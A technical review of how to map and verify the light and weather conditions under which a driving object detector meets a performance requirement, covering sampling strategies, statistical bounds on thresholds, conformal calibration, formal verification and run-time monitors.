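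| Contour tracing | Neighbours of a known crossing | 127.9 | 1 | 2.05% |

ALONSO only slightly outperforms expected feasibility and the better version of HiddenGems. The gap is larger between rules that take account of the requirement and rules that only spread out their tests. The exception is contour tracing, which finds two neighbouring settings on opposite sides of the boundary and follows the boundary from there. This worked in every run with one condition, but with three conditions the boundary is a surface, and contour tracing used most of its tests to complete one small cube of the grid after another.

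*HiddenGems* (Petrov et al., 2022) mapped the conditions under which a simulated car avoided a jaywalker, stayed in its lane and kept within acceleration limits, using a sixth of the simulations that a parameter sweep needed. Li and colleagues noticed that the paper's text and pseudocode disagree. In the text, the search concentrates more on the boundary as the tests run out, while in the pseudocode it concentrates less. Li and colleagues tried both, and the version in the text was clearly better. That makes sense, because a boundary estimated from a handful of tests is probably in the wrong place, so early tests near it would be wasted.

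The straddle rule is simpler. It picks the setting with the highest value of:

1.96 × standard deviation − |prediction − requirement|

Its weakness is that it tends to test the edges of the grid, where the model is most uncertain because it has measurements on one side only. A result there is informative about fewer other settings. In *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, a paper on finding the faintest stimulus a person can perceive, Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) found the same tendency in rules that score a test only by how it would change the prediction at its own setting. Rules that scored a test by its effect on all settings chose points in the interior, near the boundary. Their method works with yes-or-no results, so the company could also use it on a test track, where the car either hits the dummy or doesn't.

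Grids become impractical as the number of conditions grows. HiddenGems originally used 33 levels for each of two parameters, or 1,089 settings, but five parameters at the same resolution would need 39 million. Tu and colleagues avoid the grid with GUARD, which applies the straddle rule to continuous parameters. They tested a motion planner in ten driving scenarios with five parameters each and allowed every method 1,000 tests. Of the settings that GUARD predicted would pass, 5.9% actually failed, compared with 16.0% for HiddenGems. However, HiddenGems was at a disadvantage because it had to use only six levels per parameter. GUARD also identified only 59% of the failing region with confidence, so much of that region was still unresolved or wrongly classed as safe after 1,000 tests.

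### Mapping F1 everywhere

In *A progressive sampling method for object detection performance surface*, Wang, Liu and Li (2025) reconstruct a detector's performance at every combination of brightness and contrast, instead of only finding where it crosses a requirement. A single correlation function may not suit the whole surface, so they use a genetic algorithm to choose a combination of several. They report that their method needs far fewer samples than existing methods.

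With a complete surface, a company that later raises its requirement from 0.65 to 0.70 can read off the new boundary, while a map with most of its tests near 0.65 may be inaccurate at 0.70. But much of the effort of building a complete surface goes into precision that doesn't affect the decision. If the requirement is 0.65, an error of 0.02 can turn a pass into a fail when the true F1 is 0.66, but not when it is 0.78. A company with a fixed requirement should therefore concentrate its tests near the boundary.

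Both approaches assume that performance changes smoothly. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) explain in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* why a Gaussian process can misplace the boundary at a jump. If F1 drops from 0.72 to 0.55 when the camera switches exposure mode at 2,000 lux, the detector passes on one side of the switch and fails on the other, but no light level gives an F1 of 0.65. A Gaussian process fits a smooth slope through the jump and may place the crossing at 1,500 or 2,500 lux.

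They ignore the size of F1 and learn only from whether each test passed or failed. They use a support vector machine, a model that fits a dividing surface between two groups of points, and spread new tests along the current estimate of that surface. In their examples this was generally more efficient when the output had jumps, but it discards the difference between a test that passed easily and one that barely passed. Goutham, DalferroNucci and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions*, raise a different objection, that methods which test where the prediction is uncertain don't guarantee how close the estimated boundary is to the true one. They propose an alternative for problems with two parameters.

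Jumps were probably rare in Li and colleagues' experiment because each F1 value came from thousands of images and the edits did not simulate a camera changing its own settings. The company should expect jumps in tests with a real camera, which is another reason to begin with a coarse sweep of the light level.

### Small failing regions

In the two runs where ALONSO stopped too early, Faster R-CNN failed at only 6 of 729 settings in one and 13 in the other. Each finished map wrongly marked one failing setting as passing. Those errors were 17% and 8% of the failing settings, although overall accuracy was well above 99%.

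This can happen because the stopping rule allows up to 72 unresolved settings, many more than the whole failing region contains. The rule is therefore least reliable for a detector that passes almost everywhere, which is the kind companies want.

One remedy is to require more than a predicted F1 above 0.65 for a pass. Tu and colleagues divide the settings into pass, fail and unknown, and count a setting as a pass only if its probability of passing exceeds a chosen level. If that level is 0.95, a setting with a probability of 0.823, like the one in the fifteenth test, remains unknown until someone tests it. *Adaptive Design of Experiments for Conservative Estimation of Excursion Sets* (Azzimonti, Ginsbourger and colleagues, 2016) estimates the passing region as a whole to limit the risk of wrongly including failing settings, and chooses tests that reduce the number of passing ones left out.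 For the company, this would mean declaring a smaller operating domain at first and extending it as more test results come in.

These safeguards depend on the model's probabilities being right, so the company should also test a few extreme combinations that the map predicts will pass. Small failing regions are likely to be in the corners, where several conditions are strong at once.

A correct map can also contain failures that it doesn't show. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023) notes that violations can occur inside mostly safe regions. For example, an F1 of 0.70 over 7,481 images may combine excellent results on open roads with very poor ones on a street full of parked cars.

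### Applying the map to a new view

The camera moved only slightly between the three KITTI frames with four vehicles, but under the same fog and darkness the detector passed, failed and then passed again. It found the nearest parked car in the first frame and missed it in the other two. The pass/fail decision for this combination changed in 17% of all suitable pairs of consecutive frames. It also changed in 11% of pairs in clear conditions, so much of the instability comes from having only a few vehicles in each frame, where one miss has a large effect on F1.

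Li and colleagues tried to predict a single frame's map from its clear image. They used DINOv2, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar scenes. A second, small network takes this list and the detector's identity and predicts F1 at all 729 combinations of fog, low light and rain. The method then combines this prediction with measured results from the most similar frames of the same drive.

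The company can correct the prediction by testing the new frame at four settings, one clear and three with combined weather. If the detector does worse than predicted at one of them, the method also lowers its predictions at other settings where errors tended to go together in the training frames. These are the results for 6,676 frames from 40 drives, at settings that nobody had tested on the frame:

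| Prediction based on | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Average of other frames from the drive | 66.00% |
| Clear image only | 73.97% |
| Clear image and similar frames | 77.76% |
| The same, plus four tests on the new frame | 81.95% |

The four tests improved accuracy on every drive. They reduced the share of failing settings wrongly passed from 22% to 16%, and the share of passing settings wrongly failed from 31% to 27%. A 16% error rate on failing settings is far too high for deciding whether a car may drive, so the method is better suited to choosing which views to test first.

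The figures also depend on having reference frames from nearby. Li and colleagues removed frames at random, so the references often still included a frame recorded a moment earlier or later. Copying the results of the most similar frame gave the wrong decision 24% of the time. When they instead removed a continuous stretch of the drive, the error rose to 39%, slightly worse than using the average of the whole drive. Looking for similar scenes may therefore add little on a stretch of road the company has never photographed.

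### From edited weather to real weather

All of these maps describe edited images of known drives. Li and colleagues leave open whether the boundaries hold for natural weather on a new route, and there are reasons for doubt. Full-strength fog corresponds to a visibility of about 50 metres and quarter-strength fog to about 200, but the low-light scale runs from 0 to 1 without lux values, so the company can't write the low-light part of the boundary into an operational design domain. *AegisBench* is similarly limited because its severity levels rise with stated physical quantities that nobody has fitted to field measurements. Recall fell to zero in its low-light tests, and it is unclear whether the darkness or the noise was responsible.

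Results on artificial and real haze can differ greatly. In *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025), another network removed the haze from images before a YOLOv10 detector processed them. This raised mAP from 50.5 to between 77.9 and 80.5 on photographs with computer-generated haze, but only from 42.6 to between 45.5 and 46.6 on real hazy photographs. The two collections also show different scenes, so the haze may not explain the whole difference, but anyone predicting the second result from the first would have greatly overestimated it.

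Combining conditions adds a further difficulty, because real conditions interact but an editor can apply each one independently. Headlamps light up the fog in front of the car, and a wet road reflects street lamps into the camera. An edit that darkens an image and then adds grey fog includes neither effect. Even if an edit reproduces fog and darkness well separately, the company still has to check how well it reproduces them together.

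As with dim light alone, once it has converted the low-light scale to lux, it can use the results from the edited images to choose the conditions for its real tests. On a few foggy evenings, it could photograph a dummy at the roadside in combinations of light and fog near the predicted boundary, recording the visibility and lux level with each image.

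## How sure a measured threshold is

Suppose a supplier offers the company a new detector and calls it "reliable down to 5 lux", meaning that it misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians within 20 metres at any light level from 5 lux upwards.

The claim can be wrong even if the supplier reports its test honestly. The detector may have done well by chance on the pedestrians sampled, the light on them may not have been 5 lux, the test streets may have been easier than the company's own, or someone may have updated the detector since the test. Testing the detector on more pedestrians reduces only the effect of chance.

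### What 300 detections without a miss prove

If the detector misses a share p of pedestrians, the probability that it finds all of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose it found 300 out of 300 at 5 lux. The upper bound on p at 95% confidence is the value at which such a perfect result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The miss rate is therefore below about 1%. When a detector misses none of the n pedestrians in a test, and n is more than 30, 3/n is a good approximation of this bound.

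A few misses don't rule out a miss rate below 1%, but the supplier then needs a larger test:

| Misses | Independent pedestrians needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The supplier has to fix the size of the test in advance. If it keeps adding pedestrians until the detector passes, a detector that misses more than 1% will pass more often than the stated 5% of the time. The method is impractical for very strict requirements. Showing that a system misses at most one pedestrian in a billion, as in Czarnecki's sample requirement, would take about three billion independent encounters without a miss.

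### Frames from the same clip

The 300 trials have to be independent, and frames from a video are not. If a detector finds a person in one frame, it will usually find the same person a tenth of a second later. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of frames per clip, and ρ is the correlation between the detector's results on two frames of the same clip. If the supplier's 300 frames come from 10 clips of 30 and ρ is 0.5, D is 15.5. The frames are then equivalent to about 300 / 15.5 ≈ 19 independent trials, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 1% to about 14%.

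| Test without misses, ρ = 0.5 | Frames | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 clips of 1 frame | 300 | 300 | 1% |
| 100 clips of 3 frames | 300 | 150 | 2% |
| 10 clips of 30 frames | 300 | 19 | 14% |
| 10 clips of 300 frames | 3,000 | 20 | 14% |

Filming the same 10 pedestrians for ten times as long adds almost nothing, while filming 90 more people makes a large difference.

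The supplier can't estimate ρ from a test with no misses, because all the results are the same. It can estimate ρ at a darker level, where the detector misses some people, or count each clip as one trial. Ten clips without a miss then give an upper bound of 26% on the miss rate.

Assuming that errors are independent can make a dataset seem able to measure lower error rates than it can. *The P-DESTRE* (2020), which presents a collection of drone videos of pedestrians, treats recognition errors as independent trials. Comparing the frames with each other gives over 600 billion pairs, from which the paper calculates that the collection can measure error rates down to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. But the pairs reuse the same frames of the same volunteers many times, so there are far fewer independent trials.

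Near-duplicate frames also cause problems when a tester chooses a score cut-off on one set of images and checks it on another, because near-duplicates can end up split between the two. Taylor and colleagues avoid this by keeping them in the same set.

### An interval for the threshold itself

A bound at 5 lux concerns the miss rate at one light level. The company also wants to know how uncertain the threshold is, in lux. Suppose it requires its current detector to have a recall of at least 0.65 for pedestrians, and tests 200 independent pedestrians at each of five levels:

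| Light | Recall | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 lux | 0.84 | 0.79–0.89 | Pass |
| 100 lux | 0.77 | 0.71–0.83 | Pass |
| 63 lux | 0.68 | 0.62–0.74 | Undecided |
| 40 lux | 0.57 | 0.50–0.64 | Fail |
| 25 lux | 0.46 | 0.39–0.53 | Fail |

Each interval is the recall R plus or minus 1.96 × √(R(1 − R) / 200). If recall never rises as the light falls, the threshold lies between 40 and 100 lux. (Each row has its own 5% chance of error, so a tester who wants 95% confidence in all five at once needs wider intervals.)

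The company can narrow this range by assuming that recall follows a smooth S-shaped curve:

ln(R / (1 − R)) = a + b × ln(E)

E is the light in lux, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The fitted curve crosses 0.65 at about 55 lux, with a 95% interval from 48 to 64. The interval is narrower because the fit uses all 1,000 pedestrians, including those at 160 and 25 lux. The company should use 64 lux as its limit, since at 55 lux the detector is about as likely to fall short of the requirement as to meet it.

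This calculation doesn't apply directly to F1, which is not a share of independent trials. Instead, the tester can draw whole clips at random from the test, putting each one back, until the sample has as many clips as the test. The tester computes F1 at every light level from this sample, notes where it crosses the requirement, and repeats this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the crossings form the interval. Drawing whole clips keeps correlated frames together, but with only ten clips the interval will probably still be too narrow.

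### When performance doesn't decline steadily

Both ranges depend on the assumption that less light never helps. A car's headlamps can make that assumption false. Suppose the headlamps switch on automatically at 50 lux, and recall is 0.77 at 100 lux, 0.60 at 55 lux and 0.75 at 40 lux. A tester who tries only 100 and 40 lux gets two passes and wrongly concludes that every light level in between is safe. Automatic exposure can cause a similar dip if the camera changes mode at a certain brightness.

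Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) came across the headlamp effect in a simulator while working on *Testing Between the Test Cases*. They trained small neural networks to steer a car from camera images. On one of their two roads, low sun changed the images more than night did, because the terrain put the whole road in shadow while the headlamps were still off. The simulator switched them on at night. A network trained in all conditions strayed up to 2.19 feet from the lane centre in low sun, exactly its limit, but only up to 1.00 foot at night.

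They also calculated how a network trained only in clear conditions would steer on blends of clear and low-sun images. Its average steering error was 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength, but 1.87 times at 60% strength. The network would have passed if they had calculated the error only at full strength, yet it left its lane on every drive in low sun. They have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths.

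The company should therefore run its tests with the exposure control and headlamps working as they do on the road, and test just above and just below every light level at which something switches. If it fits a curve to the results, it should fit a separate one on each side of each of those levels.

### Errors that a larger sample leaves unchanged

If the light meter reads 10% too low, every level in the table is too low by the same proportion, and testing more pedestrians won't correct the error. The 64 lux limit would actually be about 70 lux. A delay between the reading and the photograph also adds error, because light under a clear sky can halve about every five minutes after sunset. If the tester took the reading two minutes before the photograph, about a quarter of the light may have gone by the time the photograph was taken.

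The uncertainty from the choice of scenes is harder to quantify. An interval computed from ten clips of one street applies to that street, and is weak evidence about one with darker hedges or more parked cars. The binomial bound can help here if the tester counts streets instead of pedestrians. If the detector meets the requirement on all of 59 randomly chosen streets, the company can be 95% confident that the detector would meet it on at least 95% of the streets in the group sampled. However, suppliers rarely choose streets at random, and no formula corrects for choosing convenient ones. Edited images add more uncertainty because they differ from images taken in real darkness. Search methods can also overlook small regions where the detector fails, as ALONSO did in two of its 190 runs.

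A software update can invalidate a threshold even if nobody retrains the network. Taylor and colleagues ran YOLOv8x through a published software package and got an average precision of 45.1 when they processed images one at a time, but 10.7 with the same weights when they processed eight at once. The package handled the padding around images of different sizes incorrectly, so many boxes landed far from their objects. To catch such errors, the company can keep a fixed set of images from near the threshold, rerun the detector on them after every software change, and check that the boxes are identical. If the camera's exposure settings change, the company needs new photographs, because the stored ones were taken with the old settings.

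### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods use labelled calibration images to choose a setting, such as the score cut-off, so that the average error on new images stays below a limit α. They work with any detector and do not require its scores to be well calibrated. Taylor and colleagues use the highest cut-off that satisfies:

(n / (n + 1)) × R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here R is the average share of objects that the detector misses in the n calibration images at that cut-off. The term 1 / (n + 1) allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses every object in the new image. With 99 images and a limit of 20%, R can be at most 19.2%. For a limit of 1%, the company would need at least 99 images even if the detector missed no objects in them.

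The guarantee holds well when the calibration images resemble the new ones. Taylor and colleagues tested it with a 20% limit on missed objects, using DAWN, a collection of real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. With a separate cut-off for each condition, YOLOv8x missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of objects in held-out images and produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. With one cut-off for all conditions, it missed 25.1% of objects in fog.

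*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to a detector's whole output. The method first chooses the score cut-off, then enlarges the boxes and adds alternative class labels until the errors in position and class also stay within their limits. A buyer has to check how such a method counts errors. One of the paper's measures for the cut-off compares only the number of boxes with the number of objects, so if a scene contains four pedestrians, four boxes on lamp posts would count as a perfect result. The method then relies on enlarging the boxes to correct their positions.

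Such a guarantee can hold for a nearly useless detector, because a box several times too large satisfies it while giving a car little information about where the pedestrian is. Taylor and colleagues encountered the padding error while reproducing this work, and they think it probably affected the original results too. In one configuration, the total error was almost the same in both studies (9.8% and 10.0%), but the original needed a box stretch of 4.54, compared with 1.24 in the reproduction.

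The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets and new images. A detector that misses 5% of people in four fifths of its images and 80% in the rest meets a 20% limit. Andéol and colleagues point out that a guarantee for every image is impossible without further assumptions.

### Why dusk breaks a conformal guarantee

The proof assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. With 99 calibration images, the new one then has a 1% chance of being the hardest of the hundred. If the 99 were taken at noon and the new one at dusk, the dusk image is very likely to be among the hardest, and the 1% no longer applies. The error doesn't average out over a journey, because the next thousand images are from dusk too.

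A known correction adds a penalty to the limit based on the total-variation distance between the two data distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Noon and dusk images hardly overlap, so the penalty is close to 1 and the corrected limit allows the detector to miss everyone. In the night tests described earlier, a cut-off chosen on clear days for a 20% limit gave a miss rate of 28–36%.

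The size of a shift is also a poor guide to how much of the guarantee is left. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of cases in which the predicted set contained the right answer fell by less than 1% in some tasks and by more than 70% in others. Standard measures detected the shift in all eight tasks, but their correlation with the drop was at most 0.19. These models aren't detectors, but the finding is a good reason not to estimate a detector's drop from how dark an image looks.

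The remedy is to calibrate on images taken at dusk. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) calibrated the boxes of a detector trained on BDD100K street images, using part of CODA, a different driving collection. They enlarged the boxes so that each would contain the whole true box at least 60% of the time. The boxes did so 72% of the time on the rest of CODA, compared with 74% on BDD100K, but they made up for badly placed detections less often on CODA. These figures cover only objects that the detector found, so they don't show how many pedestrians it missed.

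For the company, this means setting a separate cut-off for each band of light, such as 40 to 63 lux, using calibration images from that band. If the detector gives 15% of the people in a band no box at any score, no cut-off can keep misses in that band below 10%.

### Formal verification of brightness changes

A formal verifier takes a trained network, one image and a range of edits, and tries to prove that no edit in the range changes the output too much. Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ from two pixels with values of 0.5 and 0.3, and the edit adds the same brightness b, between 0 and 0.1, to both. The result is:

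2(0.5 + b) − 3(0.3 + b) = 0.1 − b

It therefore lies between 0 and 0.1 for every b in the range, including values nobody has tested. The verifier calculates such ranges layer by layer through the network until it has one for each edge of the predicted box. It then uses these to calculate the smallest possible overlap with the true box.

If the verifier let the two pixels vary independently, the same neuron could take any value from −0.2 to 0.3. This extra width grows from layer to layer, and the final range may be too wide to prove anything about a detector that is stable. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) keeps the pixels linked by adding b to the network as an extra input.

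Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, applied verification to a small network that draws one box around a runway. They used 40 synthetic images of one airport and required an overlap of at least 0.5 with the true box. These are the shares of boxes that they could prove stable, using two ways of calculating the overlap:

| Brightness setting | Simple calculation | Exact calculation |
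|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

Both columns are for the same network, so many of the boxes without a proof in the first column were stable. For contrast edits, which multiply the pixel values, the share of boxes proved stable by the exact calculation fell from 82.5% at a setting of 0.01 to 38.1% at 0.03.

These ranges are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.008 is about two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image. The strongest darkening in the tests of open-vocabulary detectors lowered a mid-grey pixel by 82 steps.

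The network also lacked the step that removes overlapping boxes, which most practical detectors need. *LipSSD* (2026) says that a proof for a full detector must cover the class, the position, the matching of boxes to objects and this later processing. It cites a recent proof for a runway detector based on YOLOv2, with images of 128 by 128 pixels. In 2024, *ROSAR* considered verification infeasible in most cases for detectors as large as YOLOX. Progress since then has been limited. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the detector benchmark, a reduced YOLOv2 with images of 52 by 52 pixels, which are too small to hold a pedestrian 100 pixels high.

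### Why a proof about brightness is not a proof about dusk

The proof covers every permitted edit of the given image, but these edits only brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount. They don't reproduce dusk, because they leave out photon noise, motion blur and headlamps. The proof also doesn't cover an image of the next street, because its pixels are different.

Ghalan and colleagues come closer to real conditions by verifying all blends between a clear image and a night image from the same simulated position. They can cover a whole route in a few minutes on one graphics processor, even when the strength of the condition varies from place to place. But a half-and-half blend of noon and night contains both faint sunlit shadows and half-strength headlamps, which never happens at dusk. They also tried a standard fog formula, which reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well,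 but they abandoned it because the steering network reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulated fog.

Verification can be combined with sampling. If the company draws 300 independent street images at random and proves the detector stable on all of them, the binomial bound applies again. The company can then be 95% confident that the detector would be stable under the same edit on at least 99% of images from those streets. The proofs remove the uncertainty about untested brightness values but not about untested images.

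A proof also applies only to the exact weights that the verifier analysed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that the robustness a verifier can prove varies greatly between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Ladner and colleagues note that, even with the same weights, results extremely close to a limit can change with numerical details of how a computer runs the network, such as rounding.

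### Checklist for a claimed threshold

Someone who has to judge a claim such as "reliable down to 5 lux" can ask the tester:

- What recall or F1 counts as reliable, at which score cut-off and minimum overlap, and for pedestrians of what size and distance?
- Where was the light meter, which way did it face, and how long before each photograph did you read it?
- Are the images real, staged or edited? If you edited them, how did the detector's misses compare with those on real images at the same light level?
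- How many different people, streets and evenings do the frames show, and how did you choose them?
- Is 5 lux the best estimate of the threshold or the cautious end of an interval?
- Which levels above 5 lux did you test, and were the automatic exposure and headlamps working as they do on the road?
- Which versions of the detector, its software and the camera settings did you test, and what has changed since?
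- If the claim rests on a conformal guarantee, did the calibration images come from the same light and the same kind of street, and how many false alarms does the cut-off cause?
- If it rests on a formal proof, which edits does the proof cover, on how many images, and is the verified network the one in the car?

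## Recognising at run time that the threshold has been crossed

The company has set its limit at 64 lux, but the car still needs a way to detect when the light has fallen below it. A monitor is a component that runs alongside the detector and raises an alarm when the detector becomes unreliable. The warning system at issue in NHTSA's Tesla investigation is such a monitor.

A harmful threshold describes performance over many images. In the earlier test of the company's detector, it missed 16% of pedestrians at 160 lux, well above the limit, and still found 46% of them at 25 lux. "The light is below 64 lux" and "the detector has just missed someone" are therefore different events, and a monitor can be good at recognising one and poor at recognising the other. There are four main kinds of monitor:

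| Monitor | What it measures | What it needs | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gauge | Light level, sun position or image statistics | A limit found in tests | Measures in the wrong place, and misses any condition without a gauge |
| Out-of-distribution monitor | How unlike the training images an image is | Training images, but no examples of failure | Raises alarms on odd images that the detector handles well, and passes familiar ones that it gets wrong |
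| Condition monitor | Time of day, weather, contrast and so on | Test images with these conditions recorded | Treats easy and hard scenes in the same conditions alike |
| Failure predictor | The image, the detector's internal features, or both | Many images on which the detector's errors are known | May not work on kinds of image absent from its training |

### Gauges for light and sun

The simplest monitor is a light sensor on the car. It is cheap and doesn't depend on the camera, but it measures the light at the car, not at the pedestrian. Under a street lamp it might read 100 lux while someone 30 metres ahead stands between two lamps in 10 lux. It also misses the light the car's headlamps cast on the pedestrian.

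The camera can serve as a second gauge. If pixel values are proportional to light, the light on the scene is roughly proportional to:

average pixel value / (exposure time × gain)

An image taken at 6,400 lux might have an average pixel value of 100 with an exposure of 1 millisecond and a gain of 1. If a later image has the same average with 10 milliseconds and a gain of 10, the scene has a hundredth of the light, or 64 lux. The estimate also depends on what is in view, because snow reflects several times as much light as asphalt.

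Leaving out the exposure settings makes the gauge much worse. *Robustness Enhancement of Object Detection in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (Tran and Park, 2021) uses the average grey value alone, on a scale of 0 to 255. Its program reports daytime at 50 or above, twilight from 20 to 50, night with street lamps from 10 to 20, and night without them below 10. Tran and Park chose these levels by trial, not from the detector's errors. On a car whose automatic exposure keeps the average near 100, this program would report daytime until the camera reached its maximum exposure time and gain.

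The car can work out when a low sun is ahead from the time, its location and its heading. The company could use the limits that the US braking rule sets for excluding tests, and raise an alarm whenever the sun is less than 15° above the horizon and within 25° of the direction of travel. This would cause false alarms under cloud and miss the glare of a low sun reflected off a glass building, but counting clipped pixels helps with both problems.

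The alarm threshold has to allow for error in the light sensor. If the sensor can read up to 20% too high, 64 lux may appear as 77, so the alarm has to start when the reading falls to 77. It should stop at a higher reading, such as 100 lux, or it will switch on and off under every street lamp.

Some conditions have no simple gauge. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) compares how well vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, recognise a wide range of driving conditions without extra training. Such a model might detect fog or a wet road, but the company would still have to convert an answer like "dusk" into a light level.

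An advantage of gauges is that a developer can estimate what share of out-of-scope uses they catch. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a component meant only for use in Germany. If half of all uses outside its intended scope occur abroad, and the car detects 99% of those from its position, the position check catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses.

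### Unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution monitor doesn't need a list of conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple one for a YOLOv5 detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It follows a method from *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025). The monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, variation in pixel values and number of edges. It raises an alarm if any of these lies at an extreme of the range found in the training images, such as the outermost 1%.

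Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, object that this is the wrong target. A network may handle unfamiliar images well and familiar ones badly, so they argue that developers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches. They illustrate the problem with a classifier of small photographs and an edit that changes brightness by a given factor:

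| Brightness factor | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

It isn't clear at which factor the images become out-of-distribution. If it happens between 1 and 2, even a monitor that detects out-of-distribution images perfectly is poor at finding the classifier's errors. Given 1,000 original images and 1,000 at factor 2, it raises 1,000 alarms, and 804 of them are false because the classifier is right about those images. It also passes the 63 original images that the classifier gets wrong, about a quarter of all errors.

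Guérin and colleagues then simulated such a perfect monitor on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, using two network designs for each. When the unfamiliar images showed objects of unknown classes, the monitor let through more than 7% of the errors in most cases. It did worse when the images differed in brightness, blur or sharpness. They also compared six real monitors and found that those better at spotting unfamiliar images did not reliably catch more errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) has since adopted their criterion.

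The objection applies to dusk. If the company adds night images to its training set, dark images resemble the training data and the monitor stops raising alarms on them. But such training often restores only part of the performance the detector loses at night, so the detector would still miss many people in images that the monitor now passes.

Defenders of these monitors can reply that nobody can collect examples of every failure in advance, and that a warning about strange images is better than none. Guérin partly accepts this in the co-authored runway study, which keeps the out-of-distribution monitor as an early filter and adds a second monitor after it. For each box the detector returns, the second monitor checks the values in the detector's last layer and raises an alarm if they fall outside the ranges recorded for correct detections in training.

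Dario and colleagues tested both on 2,212 synthetic images and on edited copies. They counted an image as wrong if it had a missed runway or a false box, with a minimum overlap of 0.7. These are some of the results per 1,000 images:

| Images | Wrong | Image statistics: caught | Image statistics: false alarms | Last layer: caught | Last layer: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 202 | 41 | 150 | 40 | 66 |
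| Strongest fog | 293 | 281 | 666 | 80 | 90 |
| Mildest noise | 319 | 319 | 679 | 39 | 114 |
| Strongest noise | 816 | 816 | 184 | 47 | 85 |

The statistics monitor caught every error in noisy images because it rejected nearly every noisy image. At the mildest noise level, the detector was still right on about two thirds of the images. Dario and colleagues consider so many false alarms acceptable because such images are rare in practice. That argument works for a faulty camera but not for dim light, which occurs every day at dusk.

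The reply is also limited because a developer can measure how often an out-of-distribution monitor raises false alarms, but not how many unfamiliar situations it recognises in general. As *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences* points out, nobody has a representative collection of everything outside the training data. Known unknowns such as dusk are easier to test, because the company can photograph them and measure how well the monitor recognises them.

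### Learning which conditions lead to errors

A condition monitor links recorded conditions to the detector's errors. *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains* (2021) is an early example. It tested how well a pretrained Faster R-CNN detected pedestrians in one mix of conditions, then used the time of day, weather and street type recorded in the BDD driving dataset to predict the detector's performance in another mix.

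To choose the conditions, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) starts from a diagram that links each ability of a system to the conditions it depends on. Developers can often state a range for each condition but can hardly define in advance how the conditions interact, so *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) estimates the permitted region from data. A company with a measured capability boundary already has such a region. Its monitor can look up the current light and fog on the map and raise an alarm when they are near the boundary.

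Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a condition monitor whose rules people can read. They ran a pretrained YOLOv5 model on BDD100K images and recorded whether it missed anything in each. The monitor's inputs were the dataset's labels for weather, street type and time of day, plus measures of brightness, contrast and blur. It sorted the images into groups, each with a typical example and a rule that predicts whether the detector will make an error. The rules are fuzzy, so an image can belong to a group to a degree. Its membership is 1 if it is identical to the typical example and falls towards 0 as the conditions differ more.

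The method found ten groups, and its rules predicted errors in two of them. One was a clear night on a city street with an average brightness of 18. The other was an overcast day on a city street with a brightness of 111, which a light gauge would have passed. Salvi and colleagues wrote both exclusions into a sample operational design domain. They then tested the monitor on the images that remained, about 87% of the validation set, and compared it with other classifiers trained on the same data. The results per 1,000 images were:

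| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors passed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 202 | 194 | 236 |
| Naive Bayes | 185 | 290 | 208 |
| Decision tree | 193 | 221 | 206 |
| Neural network | 33 | 442 | 50 |
| Fuzzy rules | 18 | 397 | 14 |

(The rows imply between 396 and 475 errors per 1,000 images, so small differences between monitors mean little.)

The fuzzy monitor raised few false alarms because it raised hardly any alarms. It caught about 4% of the errors, while random guessing caught half. About 55% of its alarms were right, compared with about 41% expected for alarms on randomly chosen images. In a second test, which counted only dangerous misses of a stopped car ahead, it caught none.

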